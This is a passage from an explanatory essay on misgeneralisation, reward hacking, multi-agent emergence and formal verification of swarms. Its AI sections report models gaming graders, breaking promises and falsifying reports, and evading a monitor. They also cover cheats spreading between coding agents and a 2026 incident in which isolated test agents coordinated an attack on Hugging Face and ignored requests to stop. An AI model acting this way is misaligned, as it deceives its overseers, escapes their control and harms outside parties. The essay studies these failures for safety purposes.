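Shah and colleagues describe a clear case. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that it didn't know at the start, earning a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow. The experimenters then substituted a partner that took them in the wrong order. The agent followed this one too, collecting penalty after penalty and doing far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its past rewards were among its inputs. The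 objective scored the behaviour badly throughout, so the reward was not at fault. (When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it merely got stuck, which is a failure of capability.)

The test is inconclusive for InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on people's preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Perhaps its training contained so few harmful questions that "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful" earned the same reward, which would make this goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told the people comparing answers to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the advice on stealing, in which case the feedback itself was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that some of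 them preferred such answers and others did not. If so, the objective did not settle whether the model should have given the advice.

The two failures need different remedies. A more accurate reward would have corrected the boat's behaviour, but the agent among the spheres already had an accurate reward and needed different training, for example with partners of varying reliability. Thompson proposed the same remedy for his circuits, and it has the same limit here, since designers can include only the conditions they think of.

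### When training on one behaviour changes others

The examples used to train a language model can also fit more than one rule. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to give the nineteenth-century names of birds, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit. Those examples fit both "use old names for birds" and "write like a person from the nineteenth century". The model followed the broader rule and asserted, for instance, that a woman's proper place is in the home.

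*Emergent misalignment* is the harmful version of this effect, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. Betley, Evans and colleagues reported it in 2025 after training a well-behaved model to write insecure code. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model then advised a bored user to try random expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. The broader misbehaviour did not appear when the user's request gave an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a cybersecurity assignment. One plausible explanation is that unexplained sabotage is characteristic of an assistant that harms people, while a requested classroom exercise is not.

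Training can change a model's behaviour even when the training data contains no examples of that behaviour. In preliminary work at Anthropic, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a model on documents that discussed the tendency of Anthropic's model Claude to reward hack but gave no examples of it. The trained model's own reward hacking increased or decreased depending on the documents.

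Reward hacking learned in ordinary training could have similar side effects. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) studies this using reinforcement learning like that behind commercial models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) cites the study as evidence that reward hacking can lead to deception and the sabotage of research. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) suggests that such results occur because the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

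*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (August 2026), a later Anthropic study, found a narrower effect. Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find and named it "Hacker Opus". Astral Codex Ten reports that it hacked, cheated and gamed benchmarks in dozens of examples. Yet it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, and it did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. When the experimenters told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, it did the things it had refused to do.

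Astral Codex Ten guesses that the innocent explanation is again the reason the hacking had such limited effects when the insecure code had such broad ones. A model might treat cheating a grader as part of getting through its training, which gives it no reason to act like a villain elsewhere. This could explain why the results differ from those of the insecure-code study, but not why they differ from MacDiarmid's, where the model also learned to cheat for reward. Both Anthropic studies used reinforcement learning, so the cause is probably something more specific, such as the starting model, the mix of environments or the tests. Giving both trained models the same tests, with and without a visible grader, would help to find it.

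The Hacker Opus result also offers only limited reassurance. Ward and colleagues cite the same study for a model that broke restrictions on helping with harmful activities and carried out cyberattacks on its own. If a model misbehaves only when a task looks graded, it may still misbehave on ordinary tasks that look graded to it. Real coding work often comes with tests and explicit success criteria, and the sessions Transluce examined included some serious misconduct.

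### Capability training and the grader

Hacker Opus learned from tasks that its trainers had chosen for their flaws. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, looked for a similar change in training meant only to improve ability. They examined four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the degree that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

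Measuring this is difficult for the same reason that CoinRun's training levels could not separate two goals. While the grader rewards what the developers want, following the grader and following the developers produce the same behaviour. A capable model may also recognise a test if its prompt describes an odd grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training:

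1. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and papers in which the grader prefers one style of Python code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used a given style.

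If f is one style and R is the share of answers that use it, then

gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f).

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents have to describe the grader and users as preferring different things, because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might reasonably infer that users shared them.

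Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early snapshots to the late ones, whichever party the grader was set against. Gaps between the other parties changed little. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model first had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it.

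| Snapshot | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Reading documents in which the grader rewards honesty made it mostly stop. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

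The rise may have occurred because later snapshots learned the documents better. The flat results for the other parties don't rule this out, since a model with no preference between users and executives would show no gap however well it learned the documents. Højmark and colleagues checked this and several other explanations and found none that adequately accounted for the rise. But their evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on coding tasks, and from snapshots that differ from the o3 the public used.

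Earlier work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that explicit reasoning about graders also increased over the same run. Højmark and colleagues found such reasoning in 30–32% of transcripts from two of the snapshots in their own tests, but they consider it a poor measure on its own because a model can act on a belief without stating it. With their measure, the average gap for one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to reward hack.

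### Changing the prompt or confining the damage

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested whether character training keeps a model from picking up bad habits from flawed tasks. It first trained versions of gpt-oss-20b on rules or values, then rewarded them on coding tasks that were open to cheating. The character training did not prevent reward hacking.

Developers who accept that some cheating will earn rewards can use *inoculation prompting* to change what the model can infer from it. They add an instruction to the training prompts that permits or requests the cheating, then omit it when people use the model. In the cybersecurity class, an innocent reason similarly kept the bad behaviour from spreading. When Ward and colleagues tried inoculation prompting on an arithmetic task, it reduced but did not eliminate the hacking that the model carried over into use. Højmark and colleagues also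 describe it as a partial remedy that can still leave undesirable behaviour in new situations.

Ward and colleagues' own method, *gradient routing*, controls where in the network the unwanted behaviour develops:

1. Developers add two new sets of neurons to each layer of an existing model, one to keep and one to delete later.
2. The model attempts the training tasks with both sets active, and the reward stays as it was, flaws included.
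3. If a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, training changes only the neurons marked for deletion, at double strength. Otherwise it changes both sets.
4. On separate tasks that offer no way to cheat, the model also trains with only the neurons to be kept, so that it learns to work without the others.
5. After training, the developers remove the neurons marked for deletion.

The arithmetic task tests this with an incomplete monitor. The model, Qwen3-8B, had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, using each number once, and return a solution and a function to check it. Since the reward depended on this function, the model could cheat by returning one that approved anything. It could also remove the check that each number appears only once, or substitute an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first of these cheats.

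When Ward and colleagues penalised attempts that the monitor flagged, the model stopped using the trick the monitor could detect, but it learned to remove the check in about 26% of attempts. Someone relying on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated. With gradient routing, the model used the detectable trick in up to 38% of attempts during training, but deleting the marked neurons reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero. The model's success on an honest version of the task was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Deleting a set of neurons without routing left cheating at about 22%, so the reduction to nearly zero depended on the routing.

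The model probably never adopted the undetected tricks because the detectable one already earned full reward. That explanation does not apply to a second experiment, in which Qwen3-32B learned from a fixed set of coding attempts, half of which contained hacks. The monitor labelled a fifth of the hacks. When a prompt told the model trained with gradient routing to cheat, it did not cheat on any of 99 test tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of them. Without that prompt, most methods had low cheating rates and gradient routing had no clear advantage. Ward and colleagues trained only one model per method in this experiment.

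Gradient routing can also remove useful skills, because honest attempts change both sets of neurons and some of what the model learns from them is stored in the set that developers delete. If the model cheats in every attempt, it has no honest work to learn from. The reinforcement-learning experiments used single-turn tasks and simple rule-based monitors with deliberately chosen blind spots, so the results may not carry over to long tasks with more complicated monitors.

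Gradient routing also needs a monitor that catches at least some of the bad behaviour during training. CoinRun's training levels produce none, because every successful run ends at the coin. The difference between the two goals appears only after somebody moves the coin.

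## When every part meets its specification and the whole does not

The CoinRun agent failed when researchers moved the coin. A system can also fail when the only change is that another system now works beside it. This matters more as companies combine AI components that different suppliers trained and tested separately.

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, define emergence by comparing two verdicts. Let F be a specification that returns true or false for any behaviour, and let πᵢ be the policy of agent i. A group of N agents shows emergence when

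F(π₁ ⊗ … ⊗ π_N) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N)

Here ⊗ means that the policies run together, and ∧ means "and". The left side is the verdict on the group, and the right side is true only if every agent passes alone. A group can pass although its members fail alone, as when two people carry a piano that neither could lift. It may also fail although each member passes, and safety engineers worry mostly about this case.

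This definition lets a tester check for emergence without asking whether anybody was surprised, but it also covers cases that hardly anyone would call emergent. If a lift can carry 500 kg, two 300 kg crates pass separately and fail together, simply because their combined weight is 600 kg. The crates are a counterexample to Altmann and colleagues' claim that their inequality implies behaviour that is more than a sum of its elements. The inequality shows that a verdict on the parts does not carry over to the whole, but it does not show whether anyone could have predicted the failure.

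### From one goal to many policies

Altmann and colleagues trace such failures to two approximations. They assume that the designers have a correct specification for the group, F\*. The designers usually can't derive each agent's behaviour from F\* directly, because they can simulate what many agents do together but can't work backwards from the result they want. An agent may also see only its own surroundings. The first approximation is therefore a local specification, F̂ᵢ, that the designers write for each agent, such as a reward and a list of what the agent can observe. The second arises when training or programming produces a policy that satisfies F̂ᵢ only most of the time.

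The second approximation also arises when training a single system, but the first arises only in groups, and better training can't repair it. If F̂₁ ∧ … ∧ F̂_N is not equivalent to F\*, every agent can satisfy its own specification perfectly while the group violates F\*.

### Two agents at a doorway

The clearest example from Altmann and colleagues is a small grid with two rooms joined by one doorway. An agent starts in each room and has to reach a target in the other. The specification for the pair is that both agents reach their targets in as few steps as possible. Each agent's own reward is −1 per step and +50 for reaching its target.

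Suppose each agent starts three cells from the doorway and its target is four cells beyond it. (These distances are invented.) Alone, either agent takes seven steps and earns 50 − 7 = 43, the best possible total. Together, they reach the doorway at the same moment, and neither can get past. In the experiment, neither agent had reached its target when the program stopped the run after 30 steps, so each would have a total of −30.

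Some of the agents planned their routes, and others learned by reinforcement learning. A learning agent observes four numbers, two for its own position and two for its target's. A blocked move leaves those numbers unchanged, so a policy that always picks its most probable action repeats the move. Neither the observation nor the reward includes the other agent, and each agent trained alone, so more training of the same kind would not have taught either of them to give way.

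Altmann and colleagues repaired the two kinds of agent differently. For the planners, they replaced the uniform penalty per step with one that depended on position. The lowest-penalty routes to the doorway then had different lengths, and one agent went round the middle of its room while the other came through the doorway. The agents reached both targets in 16.8 steps on average. For the learners, they added a target in a corner when the two agents were equally far from their goals. This sent the left-hand agent on a two-step detour, and the pair finished in 13 steps. Training succeeded for only six of the ten random starting values, which shows that the second approximation causes failures too.

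In a second grid, two agents shared the task of collecting coins. Both headed for the same coin, and the slower one trailed the faster for the whole run without collecting anything, which only wasted effort. A slight slope in the step cost, or a distance measure that counted the other agent as an obstacle, made them share the work and saved at least four steps on average.

These repairs work, but the designers had to see each failure before they could fix it. In the two-room grid, each agent's route works only if the doorway is free when the agent arrives. The new step costs ensure this for these starting positions, but neither planner's model includes the other agent. If one agent started two cells further back, they might meet at the doorway again.

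### Rushby's third component

*On Emergent Misbehavior*, by John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, describes the same kind of failure in conventional engineering. Engineers can prove that components A and B together guarantee a property P, and that A and C together guarantee Q, yet P may fail when all three run together.

For example, suppose an aircraft's data line can carry 1,000 messages a second. A brake controller sends 100 of them, and each must arrive within a hundredth of a second. A cabin display also uses the line and must never be more than ten seconds out of date. The line easily passes its tests with either device alone. Then a fault makes the display resend its data 950 times a second. The line now receives 1,050 messages a second, 50 more than it can carry. After ten seconds, 500 messages are waiting and a brake message arrives half a second late, even though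 the line and the brake controller are working correctly and the display is still well within its limit.

Connecting C can undo the proof because it gives the line behaviours that it could not have with B alone, and the proof never covered them. Adding a premise could not do this, since a conclusion that already followed would still follow. The engineers had established that A and B guarantee P, provided nothing else sends more than 900 messages a second. Nobody wrote this condition down, because it held during the test, when nothing else was connected. If the engineers had written it down, they could have checked whether C meets it, including when C is faulty.

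According to Rushby, this is why the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, certifies only complete aircraft and engines. A certificate for the brake controller alone would depend on conditions that its maker cannot guarantee. In a complete aircraft, most of those conditions are settled and can be checked.

Even a "complete" system has a boundary, and some interactions cross it. Rushby's examples include the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen. The warning systems on two airliners told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who had also seen the danger, told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed him, so both aircraft descended. Either the warning systems or the controller could have kept the aircraft apart alone. Parts of a system can also interact physically. Engineers can partition a computer so that one program cannot use up another's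 memory or time, but Rushby points out that Concorde's tyres could still damage its fuel tanks.

He also describes a different failure, in which the engineers verify every property on their list but the system violates one they never thought to include. A property is easy to omit when it has no meaning for any single part. Avoiding collisions, for example, is not a property of a brake, a steering unit or an accelerator alone, so a team that writes requirements component by component may never require it. Such properties are also a problem for the definition by verdicts, because the two sides can be compared only if F applies to one part alone.

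### Cheating that passes between agents

Language-model agents that write software often read one another's code, so each agent's behaviour depends on what its teammates have submitted. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested whether cheating can spread this way. They first trained two small models on documents about a flawed testing program, then rewarded them for passing its tests. One model learned mainly to submit a settings file that reported failed tests as passed, and the other mainly to end the program before any test could fail. Both models did well on the tests, which were the only check used in their training.

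Other models, with no such training, then received examples of the cheating models' code from different tasks and wrote solutions of their own. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter test. With ten examples, these shares of submissions were cheats:

| Model that read the examples | Settings-file source | Early-exit source |
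|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0% |

The settings file probably spread better because it looks like ordinary test equipment. GPT-5.5's low rate did not always hold when its first attempt failed and it could retry with the error messages in view. It then cheated in up to about 30% of cases, depending on whose code it had read.

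Hu and colleagues also derive when a rare cheat will spread. Suppose each agent reads k passing submissions, of which a small fraction x are cheats. The chance that one of the k is a cheat is about kx. Call the chance that the agent then cheats θ₁, and its chance of passing when it has seen no cheats u₀. Cheats then make up about kxθ₁/u₀ of the next round's passing submissions, so the fraction is multiplied in each round by

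R = kθ₁ / u₀

With five examples, a 10% chance of copying and a 40% chance of passing, R is 1.25, and the share of cheating grows from 1% to about 3% in five rounds. If the tasks are easier and the agent passes 80% of the time, R is 0.625 and the share shrinks to about 0.1%. The agent is equally likely to copy in both cases, but whether its group ends up cheating also depends on how many examples it reads and how hard the tasks are, and testing the agent alone measures neither. The formula assumes that agents pick their examples at random and never cheat unprompted. On hard tasks, Hu and colleagues estimated an R above 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the copied code included comments justifying the cheat, and cheating grew along those chains.

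Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and told them not to cheat. In one experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Press reports have cited this comparison, but it exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. The agents saw whatever their live teammates had produced, so those that saw only honest work may have had problems on which cheating was less tempting. When Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats appeared in the record, one cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the same model. The rate rose from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

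The starting rate of 44% was much higher than the 7% of agents who cheated when working alone. Vaid found that this was mostly because teams were promised that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, rather than because the agents were in teams. Lone agents given the same promise cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with no promise and an empty shared record cheated in 4 of 68.

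Seeing other agents' work still affected whether agents cheated. Vaid placed one permanent cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Over four rounds the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30%. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread this much. Warnings reduced cheating if they came early enough. In teams whose record carried no verdicts, a warning from an honest agent cut the number of cheats from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the warning.

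The two studies rank the developers' models in nearly opposite orders. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most easily influenced model. In the other, every OpenAI model copied the cheat and Claude Opus 5.5 did not. The studies used different models, tricks and instructions, so neither ranking reliably predicts how a particular team of agents will behave.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents organised itself during a test at OpenAI. The company was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them began communicating through an improvised message board. Within five days they had posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from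 METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research carried out over six days at OpenAI's offices.

The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that an error in the benchmark made impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Many agents already had the answer they were supposed to submit but had obtained it illegitimately, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had found it. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions,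 though it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents had found their answers, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

The agents formed an organisation that nobody had designed. Some looked for security flaws while others handled communication, and they developed conventions for reserving shared equipment and asking others to wait. Some had more influence than others. METR estimates that one agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task to gather information for the rest. Agents also got in one another's way, and some ignored requests to stop.

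Parts of this system did misbehave. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and joined anyway. But the evaluation scored each agent on its own task, on the assumption that the agents were isolated, much as the brake engineers assumed that the data line would be otherwise quiet. An agent that gives up its own score to help the others doesn't fit a model in which each agent simply maximises its own result.

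The evidence has limits. METR's researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts because the transcripts were so long, and METR describes those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could redact the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where the report notes otherwise.

### A missing assumption, or something more?

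Rushby suspects that "emergence" is "more glitter than substance" when people apply it to failures. In his view, the word applies only while someone doesn't fully understand the requirements, the components or their interactions. Traffic jams with no visible cause, for example, look emergent until a model predicts them by including how fast cars have to brake when stuck behind slow ones.

This view fits the doorway case very well. Without the assumption that the doorway will be free, the deadlock follows from four unchanging numbers. The late brake message follows from a subtraction. "Emergence" adds nothing to either explanation.

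It is too easy to find a missing assumption after a failure. Every test of a part assumes that nothing else will interfere, so any failure of the whole can be blamed on interference. That diagnosis explains the failure only if someone who dropped the assumption in advance could have predicted roughly what would happen. The spread of cheating partly meets this standard, since R predicts whether cheating will grow or die out, but only after experimenters have measured how readily an agent copies.

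The Hugging Face incident meets it much less well. Had OpenAI's engineers written "the agents may be able to communicate", they would have known that isolation needed checking, but they could not have deduced an attack by 700 agents. The agents might have ignored one another, or kept to the honest collaboration that some of them tried in the first hours. OpenAI points to further causes, including the models' persistence on impossible tasks, their readiness to adopt one another's goals, and a habit of communicating that it believes came from training on teamwork. These causes are plausible, but the investigators identified them largely by looking back at one incident, and how much each contributed is uncertain.

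Rushby also goes too far when he calls weak emergence merely a reflection of ignorance. Someone who knows every rule of Conway's Life has no assumptions left to discover, but may still have to run a pattern to find out what happens to it. Engineers can write down a missing assumption and check it against each new component, but when there is no shortcut for predicting the behaviour, they have to run the components together, in the same numbers and on the same tasks as in use.

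## Proving what a self-organising system will do

Running components together shows engineers what happens in the runs they try. A proof can cover every run, including those nobody would think to try. But a proof is about a mathematical model of the system and a written statement, so even a proof without errors can mislead people about the real machine.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

The best-known limit on such proofs is a theorem that the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written. Rice proved that if such a property is non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others do not, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

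No checker can tell, for every program that might control the town's traffic lights, whether it would ever turn the signals on two crossing roads green together. Suppose one could. For any program Q, we could write a controller that keeps all the signals red while it runs Q, then turns those two green when Q finishes. This controller is dangerous exactly if Q finishes, so the checker would reveal whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

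Engineers can still verify some complicated systems. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but an engineer usually has only one program to verify. If the code always turns one road's light red before it can turn the other's green, the proof of safety is short. The theorem also allows a checker that answers "don't know" in hard cases.

The theorem also concerns programs with unlimited memory. If a system has finitely many states, a computer can in principle check them all, although 300 bits of memory already allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. A neural network of fixed size performs a fixed number of operations and then stops, so the theorem does not rule out proving facts about a single output. This reasoning does not cover an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs. In practice the obstacle is usually the amount of work a proof takes, which can change enormously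 with a small change in the model.

### Checking a set of tiles

Self-assembling tiles with a threshold of 2 can imitate any computer, so no procedure can tell for every tile set whether it will ever stop growing. But a designer normally needs to know only whether the tiles build one given structure and nothing else. In *Combinatorial optimization problems in self-assembly*, Adleman, Cheng and colleagues (2002) gave a method for checking this in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They compared the method to a program verifier.

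In the standard model, where single tiles join a growing seed, a check can go like this:

1. Grow the structure from the seed, placing only tiles that belong to the target. If growth stops early, the tile set fails.
2. Check that no further tile can join the finished target.
3. For each position except the seed's, grow the target again as far as possible with that position left empty. Then check whether any wrong tile could join there.

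For a structure of 100 tiles, the third step takes 99 regrowths, even though the tiles could arrive in an enormous number of orders. These regrowths are enough because extra neighbours can strengthen a tile's attachment but never weaken it. If a wrong tile could join earlier, it could therefore also join the largest structure that leaves its position empty.

In a test tube, partly built pieces can also join one another. The two-handed model allows this, and Caballero, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Unique Assembly Verification in Two-Handed Self-Assembly*, proved that the same question then becomes coNP-complete, even with a threshold of 2. When a tile set fails, there is still short evidence of the failure, such as two pieces of the target that can join into a structure that doesn't belong to it. That evidence is hard to find because a structure has a huge number of possible pieces, and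 no known method is fast in every case. The proof translates a logical formula into tiles so that a stray structure can form exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula.

Caballero and colleagues also survey other versions of the problem:

| What can join | Difficulty of checking for a unique result |
|---|---|
| Single tiles join a seed | Polynomial time |
| Single tiles join a seed, and some glues repel | coNP-complete |
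| Any two pieces, threshold 1 | Polynomial time |
| Any two pieces, threshold 2 | coNP-complete |
| Any two pieces, but the target's bonds form no loops | Polynomial time |
| Any two pieces, with some small pieces built beforehand | Believed harder than coNP |
| Any two pieces, mixed in several stages | PSPACE-complete, believed harder still |

The shortcut fails when glues can repel, because an extra neighbour can then push a tile away. All these results describe the worst case, so a particular tile set may be easy to check even in a difficult model. Still, the standard model is easy to verify partly because it omits something that real tiles do.

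### Two robots on a small grid

Requirements for a robot swarm, such as "no robot gets lost for good", usually concern its behaviour over time. Engineers can write these in *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("at some later time") to ordinary logic. *Model checking* then explores every reachable state of a formal model of the swarm to determine whether the requirement holds.

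In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues applied temporal verification to the alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep a swarm together using only short-range radio. A robot normally drives forward. If it has fewer than α neighbours in range, it turns round. When it has enough neighbours again, it turns in a random direction, which stops the swarm from collapsing into a clump.

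Their simplest model has two robots on a 5 × 5 grid whose opposite edges join, so a robot leaving at the top reappears at the bottom. Each robot faces north, south, east or west, moves one square per step, and can detect the other in any of the eight surrounding squares. It is either driving normally or trying to get back, and α is 1. That gives each robot 25 × 4 × 2 = 200 possible states, and the pair 40,000. The property is

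□◇con₁ ∧ □◇con₂

where conᵢ means that robot i is connected. In words, whatever has happened so far, each robot will be connected again at some later time. The robots may lose touch, but not permanently.

The check amounts to the following steps:

1. List every allowed starting state, with the robots in different squares, within range and facing any way.
2. Work out every possible next state. A random turn produces more than one.
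3. Repeat until no new states appear.
4. Search for a loop of states in which one of the robots is never connected. A run that breaks the property must eventually stay among such states, and since there are finitely many, it must return to one of them.
5. If there is such a loop, print a route into it. Otherwise the property holds for every run of the model.

Suppose robot A is in column 1 facing west, and robot B is beside it in column 2 facing east. One step later they are in columns 0 and 3, which are two apart across the joined edge, so they are out of range. Both turn round and move back, so they are side by side again. Each then turns north or south at random. If they choose the same direction, they travel together forever. If they choose opposite directions, they go out of range for one step, turn back, meet and choose again.

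The checker has to follow all these branches from every starting state. When both robots moved at the same time, it found no bad loop on any grid from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8, and each check took less than a second.

### The third robot

The property is false with three robots. In the checker's counterexample for a 5 × 5 grid, robots 1 and 2 are in the same column, both heading north, and robot 3 is in the next column, heading south.

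| Step | Row of robot 1 | Row of robot 2 | Row of robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Robot 3 loses contact after one step and turns round, but by then it is two rows behind robot 1. All three move at the same speed, so it never catches up. Robots 1 and 2 still have each other, which meets the threshold (α) of one neighbour, so they do not turn back. Widening the radio range to two squares did not remove the failure. Raising α to 2 did not remove it either, and led to runs where all three robots drove the same way forever, each searching for a second neighbour.

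Julien Nembrini, who devised the alpha algorithm, had already described how a robot or group can break away if only a single link connects it to the rest. He had also designed a "beta" algorithm to prevent this. Dixon and colleagues reproduced the failing runs in a separate simulation, so an error in the formal model is unlikely to explain them.

The favourable result for two robots depends more heavily on the model. The property was false even for two robots in all three arrangements where robots moved one at a time. Dixon and colleagues had expected one of these arrangements to be the most realistic, since real robots have no common clock. They later preferred simultaneous movement because the real robots move at almost the same speed and check their connections several times per step. This is a good physical reason, but they settled on it after seeing the results. *Symmetry Reduction Enables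 Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours of Swarm Navigation Algorithms* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2019) left simultaneous movement out of its results because it lets two robots swap squares, which real robots cannot do.

The other problem is the number of states, which grows 200-fold with each added robot. Two robots have 40,000 states and three have 8 million. Simulations of the algorithm typically use 40 robots, which would have about 10⁹² states even on this tiny grid.

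### Larger grids and swarms of any size

Many of those states differ only in where the group is and which way it is heading. Three robots heading north in formation behave just like the same formation heading east from another corner. Antuña and colleagues therefore fixed one robot's position and direction and described the others relative to it. For three robots taking strict turns on an 8 × 8 grid, this cut the model from about 403 million states to 3.1 million. Checking the property on a 6 × 6 grid took 7 minutes instead of almost 10 hours, and the largest manageable grid for three robots grew from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16.

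It helped much less with the number of robots. A full check of four robots on a 6 × 6 grid did not finish within the five-day limit, although restricting the starting positions let the checker find a counterexample. Antuña and colleagues also wrote their own model of the alpha algorithm with more detailed collision avoidance. Checking this model gave "true" for two robots taking strict turns on a 5 × 5 grid, where the earlier model had given "false". They could not tell which model, if either, was wrong.

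*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) describes a way to check whether a property holds for swarms of every size. The method tracks a few robots exactly. For the rest, it records only which individual states contain at least one robot, not how many. If the property holds in this simplified system, it holds for every larger swarm. If it fails, the failure may come from the simplification, so the method looks for a *cutoff*, a number of robots beyond which the result cannot change.

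For the alpha algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid, the cutoff was three. The search for it took about nine minutes, and checking three robots took another 15 seconds. Since three robots fail, every larger swarm in this model can fail too. Checking seven robots directly would have been impossible, as the program ran out of time. (The paper gives α as 2, but its results fit an α of 1, since it reports that two robots pass.)

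This is a remarkable result from so little computing, but "false" means only that at least one run fails. In the run that Kouvaros and Lomuscio describe, all the robots start in one square, one drives west and the others drive east. If 40 robots picked their directions at random, one would head the opposite way from all the rest about once in 10²² attempts. Other starts may also fail, but the proof does not show how often. The model also has no collision avoidance. For some systems, no cutoff exists and the search never ends.

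Real robots also move smoothly through space, which a grid model leaves out. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) models robots that synchronise their flashing lights, using clocks that run continuously but can also jump. Each robot's clock rises steadily until it reaches a limit, when the robot flashes and the clock returns to zero. Every other robot then multiplies its own clock's value by a fixed factor. If the limit is 1 and the factor is 1.2, a clock at 0.9 jumps to 1.08, which is past the limit, so it also resets and the two robots are in step.

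No procedure can determine exactly which states every system of this kind can reach. Tools therefore calculate a set that includes every state the system can reach, usually within a limited time or number of jumps, but that may also include states it cannot reach. If the set contains no dangerous state, the system is safe within those limits. If it does contain one, the system may or may not be able to reach it.

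### Rules designed together with their proof

In all these cases, designers wrote plausible rules and then looked for a proof. The alternative is to choose the rules so that a proof exists.

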